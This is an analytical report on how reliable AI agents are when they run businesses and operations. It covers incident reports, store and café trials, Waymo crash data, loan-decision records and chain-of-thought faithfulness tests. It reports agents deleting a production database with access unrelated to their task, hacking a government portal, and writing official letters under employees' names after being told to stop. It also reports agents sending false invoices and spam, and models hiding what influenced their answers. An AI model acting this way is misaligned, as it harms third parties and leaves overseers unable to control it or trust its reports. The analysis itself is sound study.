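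PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar accident on April 24, 2026. Aquino (2026) interviewed its founder, Jeremy Crane, in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. Crane had given a routine job to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it had trouble with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage unit, using access rights unrelated to its task, and this deleted the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

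The rental companies lost their reservation records, and the backups seemed to have disappeared too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, also mentions significant data loss. But Railway, the company that stored the data, soon recovered it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway has an interest in saying so, but Tom's Hardware also quotes Crane announcing the recovery on April 27. The first reports therefore overstated the permanent loss, although Crane was still working to restore service 30 hours after the deletion.

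The third case had a victim outside the company that ran the agent. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal contained only non-sensitive information, such as spending figures. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence that the agent saw personal information.

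The direct damage was apparently small, but the response was slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach. It used an address meant for public tips, and agency staff first noticed the email the next day. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that email was sent. The government has since set up a taskforce, and the case has strengthened its push for an AI safety law in 2027.

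Three cases can't represent all severe errors. Lemkin and Crane described their own cases on social media, but a firm that loses its customers' data has good reason to keep quiet. All three cases also ended better than they might have, and none forced an organization to close.

### The end of Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost its independence because of an automated failure on August 1, 2012. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new trading software to seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the last one. When the market opened, incoming orders activated an obsolete function on that server, which kept trading because it did not detect that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460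 million.

Within a week, investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company. In December, Knight agreed to a takeover by its competitor Getco. One morning's failure outweighed an average performance that had been good enough to make Knight a market leader.

Knight's software was ordinary code that followed fixed rules, so the case is no evidence about how often AI agents fail. It does show how selection can act on a severe error. The loss used up so much of Knight's capital that the firm needed a rescue within days, whereas Hannan and Freeman's argument might suggest that clients and investors would gradually tire of an unreliable firm. Selection removed a firm whose controls the Commission judged inadequate, but it did not remove automated trading, since Getco was itself a high-speed automated trader. Knight's system had sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error before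 the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

OpenAI keeps a public list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The true number is probably much higher. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

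OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of runs, which gives a rare hint of how many runs are uneventful. If "billions" means two billion, 19 incidents would be about one in 100 million runs. If 20,000 of the incidents under investigation were OpenAI's and turned out to be real, the rate would be one in 100,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and neither would apply to a business, because OpenAI was training and testing its agents, not using them to serve customers.

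A company can estimate its agent's failure rate better by counting its own runs than by relying on incident reports. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n runs without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the refund desk, which handles 200 requests a day.

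| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 41 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 41,000 years |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000. The count may also have to restart when the model changes, although the old model's record would still be some evidence about the new one. The desk would need about five months to collect 30,000 clean runs, which is also the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

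A supplier could count failures much faster than any one shop could. If 1,000 shops used the same agent in the same way, together they would handle 30,000 requests in under four hours. But the shops would have to report their failures, and one afternoon's requests would not include the problems that arise only at the end of the tax year.

The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and found no real cases at the highest severity level. Under the rule, even ten million runs without such a case would put the rate below 3 in 10 million. But OpenAI designed that level for rare, serious misbehavior such as deliberate scheming, so an accidental deletion might not have counted. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because employees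 had deliberately provoked the agent.

Automated checks can miss even serious cases. In one of the June incidents that Forlini describes, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the AI model grading its work marked some of the answers correct. A researcher who relied on that grader would have counted some of those runs as error-free.

### What a rare loss costs

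A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million costs $100 per request on average, so no shop should accept that risk if the refund agent saves $5 of a clerk's time on each request. A shop handling 200 requests a day would have about seven such losses a year. The agent would break even at one loss in 200,000 requests. To show that the rate was below that, the shop would need 600,000 requests without such a loss, which would take more than eight years.

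The average understates the problem for a firm that can't survive the loss. Unless an insurer will cover the loss, the owner has to consider how likely the firm is to avoid it altogether. A small shop with ten requests a day has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a severe error. Most such shops would have a clean record after a year, and an investor could not distinguish them from shops whose agents were truly safe. Selection would therefore be slow to weed out the unsafe shops, and which ones failed first would depend partly on chance.

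Aviation regulators set stricter targets for more severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The agency's guidance allows hazardous but not catastrophic failures up to once in 10 million hours, and major ones up to once in 100,000. A refund desk does not need the strictest of these standards, but the principle that worse failures should be rarer applies to any business.

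Nobody can confirm the strictest target by watching aircraft fly, because that would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Engineers instead combine parts whose failure rates they can measure. If each of two independent parts fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This reasoning is much weaker for two AI models, since their errors often coincide. Aviation regulators rely largely on strict rules about how engineers write and check software, and a language model does not fit those rules well because it learns its behavior from data.

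### People cause disasters too

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other companies' code, deleted the wrong database while trying to fix a problem. The site was down for about 18 hours, several kinds of backup didn't work, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of data. Its permanent loss was worse than PocketOS's, and no AI was involved. An agent can therefore be worth using without being perfect, as long as it causes less expected damage than the employees it replaces.

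The human rate is rarely available either, but surgery is an exception. In a 2006 study, Mary Kwaan and three colleagues searched a malpractice insurer's records for operations on the wrong part of the body. They found 25 cases among about 2.8 million non-spinal operations, or one in about 113,000. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the insurer did not hear about every case.

That figure describes surgical teams working with checklists and colleagues, so it would be unfair to compare it with an agent working alone. It is still a demanding standard. An AI system would need about 340,000 operations without such an error to show that it was at least as safe. A hospital that performs 20,000 operations a year would take 17 years to reach that number. The hospital can't verify its own surgeons' rate any faster, but it can rely on other hospitals' past results because next year's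 surgeons will have much the same training and abilities as this year's. Past results are a less reliable guide to AI systems because the models change quickly.

People may also be better at limiting the damage from their mistakes. Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He offers no data for this, and Railway had reason to emphasize the agent's behavior over the design of its own service. A clearer difference is that people work more slowly, so a clerk deleting records one at a time gives colleagues a chance to intervene.

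### Limiting the damage

A company can reduce the harm from severe errors without reducing how often they occur. Before the PocketOS accident, customers who deleted a storage unit through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the delay did not cover programs that sent the same command directly. After the accident, Railway extended the delay to all deletions. If the same agent made the same mistake today, Crane could reverse it, even though nobody has changed the model.

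The refund desk could use several limits of this kind.

| Limit | At the refund desk | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A nightly copy of the order database, in an account that the agent can't open | Orders since the last copy, and the time needed to restore the rest |
| Spending limit | $100 per refund and $10,000 a day, unless a clerk approves more | Up to $10,000 for each day that nobody notices |
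| Delay | The bank sends each refund after 24 hours | Mistakes that nobody notices within a day |
| Narrow access | The agent can read orders but can't delete them | Wrong decisions about individual refunds |

Suppose these limits reduce the worst loss from $1 million to $10,000. A 1-in-10,000 chance of that loss then costs an average of $1 per request instead of $100, so the agent is worth using if it saves $5 per request. At that saving, it breaks even at one severe error in 2,000 requests. The shop can rule out a higher rate after 6,000 requests without a severe error, which takes 30 days instead of the more than eight years needed without the limits.

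The shop needs a daily limit as well as a limit on each refund. Most of Knight's 4 million trades would have looked normal individually, but together they ruined the firm. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, so a control that stopped trading after five minutes might have held the loss to about $50 million.

Written instructions are not a substitute for such limits. Lemkin had told his agent to change nothing, and Crane had given his agent explicit safety rules. A limit works when another system enforces it and the agent cannot change that system. Limits also make customers wait a day longer for their money and require clerks to spend time approving large refunds. They reduce the agent's autonomy in the riskiest cases but let it work unattended in all the others.

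Delays and backups work only if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane knew within minutes because his customers texted him. OpenAI took almost two months to record the Medicare breach, so a 48-hour delay would not have helped.

Some actions also cannot be undone. Restoring a database does not make stolen information secret again. The ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, discusses a much smaller case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not reverse the removal. A spending limit would not have helped that customer, because the assistant's user lost nothing. A firm has less reason to pay for limits when strangers bear the harm, and selection gives it no reason to do so unless those strangers can find out what happened and make the firm pay.

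## Field records of operations run by AI

Records of a business that an AI agent has managed for months are a fairer basis for judging reliability than incident reports, because they cover ordinary days as well as accidents. In most of the trials published since 2025, an agent made nearly every decision for a small business, from prices to staff, and most of these businesses lost money. The best results come from services in which AI does one job many thousands of times.

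### A shop in an office refrigerator

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and exchanged messages with the customers, who were Anthropic's employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without disclosing this to the agent.

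The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into giving discounts. After one customer pointed out that almost everyone qualified for the employee discount, the agent announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

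The return of the discounts matters more to Hannan and Freeman's argument than the loss does. The shop's pricing policy changed twice in a few days, although nobody had edited the agent's model or instructions. An agent can therefore fail to reproduce its routine from one day to the next even when both stay the same.

A second report with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months up to December. The agent now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It had a customer database and a web browser, and it could always see what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

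Anthropic lists making the agent follow set procedures among the changes that helped most. The agent had been quoting prices and delivery dates immediately, so new instructions made it check both first. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up, but they were more realistic. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

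Both agents still needed a lot of human help. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system in their newsroom manipulated it into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

It is unclear what caused the improvement, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and its employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said after a year that he didn't think humans could do much better (Fortune, 2026). He may be right about a vending machine, but no person ran a similar machine for comparison, and he has an interest in the answer. The business was also small, with total sales of just over $14,000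 for seven machines at various companies, or about $2,000 each (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025).

### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. In its first two weeks, Luna hired staff but made mistakes in their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

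In September the store was still losing money, though Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that its employees were satisfied.

The agent had also written an attendance policy for the staff. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the policy and someone had to remind it. A human manager might also have let the lateness continue, out of kindness or to avoid an argument, but would probably have remembered the rule.

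The cause is probably the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at one time. An agent that works for months produces far more text than fits, so earlier events drop out unless the agent saves them in its notes and later looks them up. The policy was easy to copy and store, but it could be part of the routine only if it was in the context window on the day an employee came in late.

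Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make and serve the coffee. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona arranged electricity and internet service, advertised for staff, and opened accounts with wholesalers. But on some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the agent loses track of its past orders once they leave its context window.

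The bread is a small but direct example of unreliability in Hannan and Freeman's sense, because a customer who came for a sandwich could not count on getting one. The baristas limited the damage. Willison (2026), in a May 5 blog post, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the agent then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

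Some mistakes affected people outside the café. The agent applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit using a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. Willison considers it unethical to take up strangers' time this way and wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders.

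PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a more serious problem. The agent wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee and, after being told to stop, wrote again under another employee's name. The letters would have misled an official who later tried to find out who had made the application. This is a failure of accountability as Hannan and Freeman define it, even if the application was otherwise correct.

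By mid-May, the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its budget. Setup costs explain some of that spending, but business did not pick up later. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model equaled or exceeded the café's revenue. Early sales were roughly $200 a day, which would take 20 purchases at $10 each, so many of the first customers were probably curious about the AI and did not return.

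### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' trial of December 2026, three leading models each started five businesses, so it comes closer than one store and one café to showing how much results would vary if the same model started again. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business began with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The agents chose what to sell and were supposed to work without human help. They could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer easy refunds.

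All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. The table uses their individual results to show how widely each model's losses varied.

| Model | Sales | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 | $95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 | $171 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 | $73 |

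GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, filed 21 requests for human help, and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales but spent much more on advertising. Of its five businesses, the one selling funeral programs had the highest revenue, $338, and the largest loss.

Gemini 4 Neon had the lowest average profit but the most consistent results. Five businesses per model are too few to rank the models reliably on either measure. The businesses also sold different things, so some of the variation comes from the products rather than the agents.

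The trial includes one rough human benchmark. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same clicks and prices, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of about $700. The five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so they would nearly have broken even, not counting any extra delivery costs or the cost of running the model.

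Clear rules may have prevented worse behavior in Andon Labs' trial. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a September trial in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours and used about $2,800 worth of computing, nearly eight times what they spent on everything else. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, which the researchers voided, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The two trials used different models, so the rules may not be the only reason Andon Labs' trial went better.

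### What a loss does not prove

A shop's first months are a poor test of its manager. Many new shops lose money at first, and about one in five new American businesses with employees closes within a year. A 77-hour trial is even harder to interpret, because a person starting a funeral program business would probably not have made a profit in that time either. Andon Labs would have to open several similar cafés and give half of them human managers to separate the agent's effect from the effects of the location and the product.

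Simulations can partly substitute for field records. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and the company repeats the year five times. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074 (about 7%), and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, plus or minus $2,094 (about 19%). GPT-6 Astra's results were fairly similar across runs, but consistently far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn.

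Profit is also a poor guide to reliability, since a dependable café with nine customers a day will still go bankrupt. At the Stockholm café, much of the customers' experience depends on the baristas, who could make a badly managed café seem dependable.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise Andon Labs. If the publicity is worth more to the company than the store loses, the store can stay open indefinitely, like the permanently failing organizations that Meyer and Zucker described. Its survival would then be weak evidence about whether selection favors AI managers.

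### Driverless taxis

The strongest evidence that an AI-run operation can be reliable comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its cars brake, turn and give way without anyone's approval. In a confusing situation, a car can request advice from a remote worker, who does not steer it. In Feng and colleagues' terms, a person is a consultant in these situations and at most an observer the rest of the time.

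In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo compared the cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. They built the comparison in four steps:

1. They counted the crashes that Waymo must report to the US government, whoever was at fault, on trips without a human driver.
2. They estimated human crash rates from police records and mileage in the same areas.
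3. They raised the human rate for injury crashes, because government researchers estimate that about a third of them never reach the police.
4. They gave more weight to the kinds of streets where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The second figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, were similar, with roughly 90% fewer crashes causing serious injuries and 80% fewer causing any injury.

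Critics object that Waymo's own employees did the analysis and chose the adjustments. The adjustment for unreported crashes makes the cars look better, but not by enough to change the conclusion. If the human rate included only crashes that the police recorded, an 80% reduction would shrink to about 71%. A separate comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, based on liability claims over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

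A second objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The engineer Philip Koopman has argued for comparing driverless cars with a careful, competent driver instead. That standard makes sense for deciding how safe the cars should be, but organizational selection depends on how the cars compare with the drivers they replace. Many of those are professional taxi drivers, who may be better or worse than average.

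The record also provides little evidence about deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, Waymo would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. By September 2025, it had driven about half that distance, and there had already been at least one fatal crash in which a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo car.

### Faults that affect the whole fleet

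Crash rates are averages over millions of miles, so they can hide mistakes that many cars make in the same situation. In the fall of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo changed its software in November, but the district reported more cases afterward, and in December the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles. Waymo had to correct only one program, whereas the district would have had to change the habits of many human drivers. Until Waymo corrected the program, however, every car on the road had the same fault.

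On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm what they had detected. So many requests came in at once that replies were delayed, and some cars stood still and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended service until the next day.

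Requesting advice had worked as a safeguard as long as the cars needed it at different times. For example, 20 remote workers who each take 30 seconds to answer a question could handle 40 requests a minute. That would be ample if the cars sent ten a minute, but if 600 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait 15 minutes for an answer.

The power cut probably had little effect on Waymo's injury rate, because stopped cars rarely hurt anyone. The stoppage was still a serious reliability failure, because passengers could not count on a taxi arriving. Many human taxi drivers kept working that evening. Some probably handled the dark intersections badly, but no single problem stopped them all.

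### Twice as much code

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He et al. followed 802 software developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer did double, and the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

If the share of reverted changes stays constant while output doubles, a team that used to make 100 changes a month and undo three now makes 200 and undoes six. The people who repair the damage have more work, even though each change is as likely to last as before. Reverts are also an incomplete measure of quality, because developers undo only the mistakes they notice and may patch smaller ones instead.

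People still supervised this work, so it was not AI-run by the definition used here. The study shows that a firm can greatly increase its use of AI without making its output noticeably less dependable. It can't show what would have happened without the reviewers, and the paper's title suggests they were already struggling to keep up.

### What the reliable operations share

Waymo and the software company differ from the shops in three main ways.

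| Operation | The AI's task | What people measure | What happens when the AI is unsure or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market and the café | Nearly all decisions in a business | Sales and spending, and mistakes that staff happen to notice | Staff improvise |
| Project Vend, second phase | Stock, prices and customer requests | Profit on each item and each week | People step in, and set procedures prevent some mistakes |
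| Waymo | Driving between two points in an area it has mapped | Every mile and every reportable crash | The car stops or asks a remote worker |
| Software company | Writing changes to programs | The share of changes later undone | A developer rejects the change or restores the old version |

A narrow task helps because the same situations come up often enough for engineers to find and fix problems. Constant measurement lets them see whether a fix worked. For example, the Austin school district's records showed that Waymo's fix had not. A preset fallback limits the damage in the meantime. Project Vend supports this explanation to some extent, since the shop improved as its agent got better records and more procedures, even though its task stayed fairly broad.

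The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, however. Alphabet has spent many years and billions of dollars on software built for driving, whereas Anthropic did not train its shopkeeper for the job. An agent with equally expensive training might run a café well. The two groups are also judged by different measures. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost more than $4 billion in 2024, so Waymo might look no better than the café if profit were the only measure.

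AI can also fail at a narrow task. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* that Starbucks introduced an AI tool nationally solely to count stock, then scrapped it.

Even a fixed fallback can do harm if it doesn't fit the situation. Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, had the same narrow task and a similar kind of fallback. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then misjudged the type of collision and followed its rule for pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

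The refund desk could have all three features. Its task is narrow, its owner can count disputed refunds every day, and the agent can pass doubtful cases to a clerk. But the owner would have to plan for days when many cases become doubtful at once. If a parcel company's tracking system fails, the agent may be unable to confirm any returns that morning and may send the clerk 150 requests instead of the usual ten.

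## Whether AI decision records satisfy regulators, auditors and courts

Refused loans are a good test of accountability in Hannan and Freeman's sense, an organization's capacity to document its actions and reconstruct its decisions. Lending is more tightly regulated than customer refunds, where a dispute involves a few dollars and the customer will probably complain only to the shop. In the United States and the European Union, people who are refused a loan can usually demand to know why, and a regulator or judge may check the answer.

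Suppose Dana asks an online lender for $15,000 to buy a car. The lender's AI agent reads her application, bank statements, credit report and a short letter about why she needs the car, then turns her down. Nobody at the lender sees the case. In its notice, the lender tells her that her debts are too high for her income. If she objects, the lender may face four demands.

| Demand | What the lender has to produce |
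|---|---|
| A record | What the agent received, did and decided, and when |
| Reconstruction | A way for someone else to work through the decision again |
| Reasons | The facts that led to the refusal |
| Someone who answers for it | A person or company that must correct a wrong decision or pay for it |

A lender can meet one of these demands and fail another. It might have a complete log of a loan refusal but not know what caused it. Or a manager might apologize and pay compensation but be unable to find the file.

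### Keeping a record

AI's clearest advantage is record-keeping. A lender's software can store every document an AI agent read, every request it sent to another system, its instructions, the model's version number and all the text it wrote. A loan officer typically leaves a form and a few lines of notes, perhaps written after the decision. Those notes are unlikely to mention that the applicant sounded nervous on the phone, even if that affected the decision.

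The EU's AI Act will require logs from systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* (Mishcon de Reya) requires companies that use them to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

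Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act to delay them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Article 113*, they now take effect on December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Six months is short for a loan that might run for five years. US lenders have to keep an application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant their decision, but an applicant has five years to sue for credit discrimination. A lender could lawfully have deleted Dana's file before her lawyer asked for it, unless the lender knew of an investigation or a lawsuit.

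### Working through the decision again

An investigator can reconstruct Dana's refusal by reading the log or by running the agent again on the same file. The log records which documents the agent opened and in what order. A rerun is less dependable, because suppliers retire models, and even an unchanged model may produce different decisions on a close case between runs. If the rerun approves the loan, the investigator can't tell whether the model has changed or the refusal was partly chance.

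Rerunning the original model many times can settle that question, if the model is still available. If it refuses Dana in 11 of 20 runs, her case could almost as easily have gone the other way.

A bank can't check a loan officer's decision by having the same officer decide the case afresh, because the officer will remember the file or may have left the company. The bank can give the file to a second officer, but noise audits of insurance underwriters suggest that two professionals may often disagree.

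The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of US public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must test these controls too. The auditing standard, AS 2201, ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking the staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself, so an auditor could not rely only on an AI agent's own description of how it approves loans.

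The auditor repeats a control by applying the lender's policy to the same documents and comparing the result with the original decision. This works equally well for decisions by people and by AI, because the auditor is checking whether the decision was correct and doesn't need the original decision-maker.

Auditors may apply the lighter testing they use for software to AI agents that haven't shown the same consistency. They commonly examine 25 to 60 examples of a control that employees perform many times a day, but may test a fully automated control only once. Under AS 2201, they can also rely on an earlier year's test if the program has not changed and the company properly controls who can change it. Both practices assume that a program that worked once will keep working.

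If an agent decides the same file differently on different days, a careful auditor would sample its work as they would an employee's. Even 25 correct decisions in a row would show only that the error rate was probably below 11%. A lender that rents the model may also be unable to prove that the supplier has not changed it.

Dana's refusal would probably never come up in such an audit. Wrongly refusing a loan does not make the lender's accounts inaccurate, so auditors have much more reason to examine the loans the agent approved.

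Bank supervisors also examine how banks use models, and from 2011 their main guidance was SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the revised guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. At a large bank, it would apply to a conventional credit score that an AI agent reads but not to the agent itself. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

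### Testing whether a model admits what swayed it

A lender could store a reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, and treat it as the reason for each decision. That would satisfy an investigator only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually caused the output.

Researchers usually can't observe the cause directly, so they plant one:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
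2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint presumably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the model's working acknowledges the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so looking thorough does not make an explanation more likely to be faithful.

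Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Cases in which the working acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
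| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models disclosed a hint's influence most often when the hint looked like cheating. They did so least often when the hint was an expert's opinion or their own earlier answer, and influences of that kind are more likely to appear in a loan file.

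These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. The table uses the verdicts of one AI judge. Young's other method, which searched for key phrases before consulting a panel of AI judges, gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier one. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the company hosting the model may have updated it since the first test. Similarly, if a lender tries to replay an old decision on a model hosted by another company, that company may have updated the model since the decision was made.

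The final answers were much less informative than the working. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' workings but only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of workings and no answers. Dana's notice resembles an answer, so a lender that discards the working loses the more informative text. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the working, which may leave out the part that matters.

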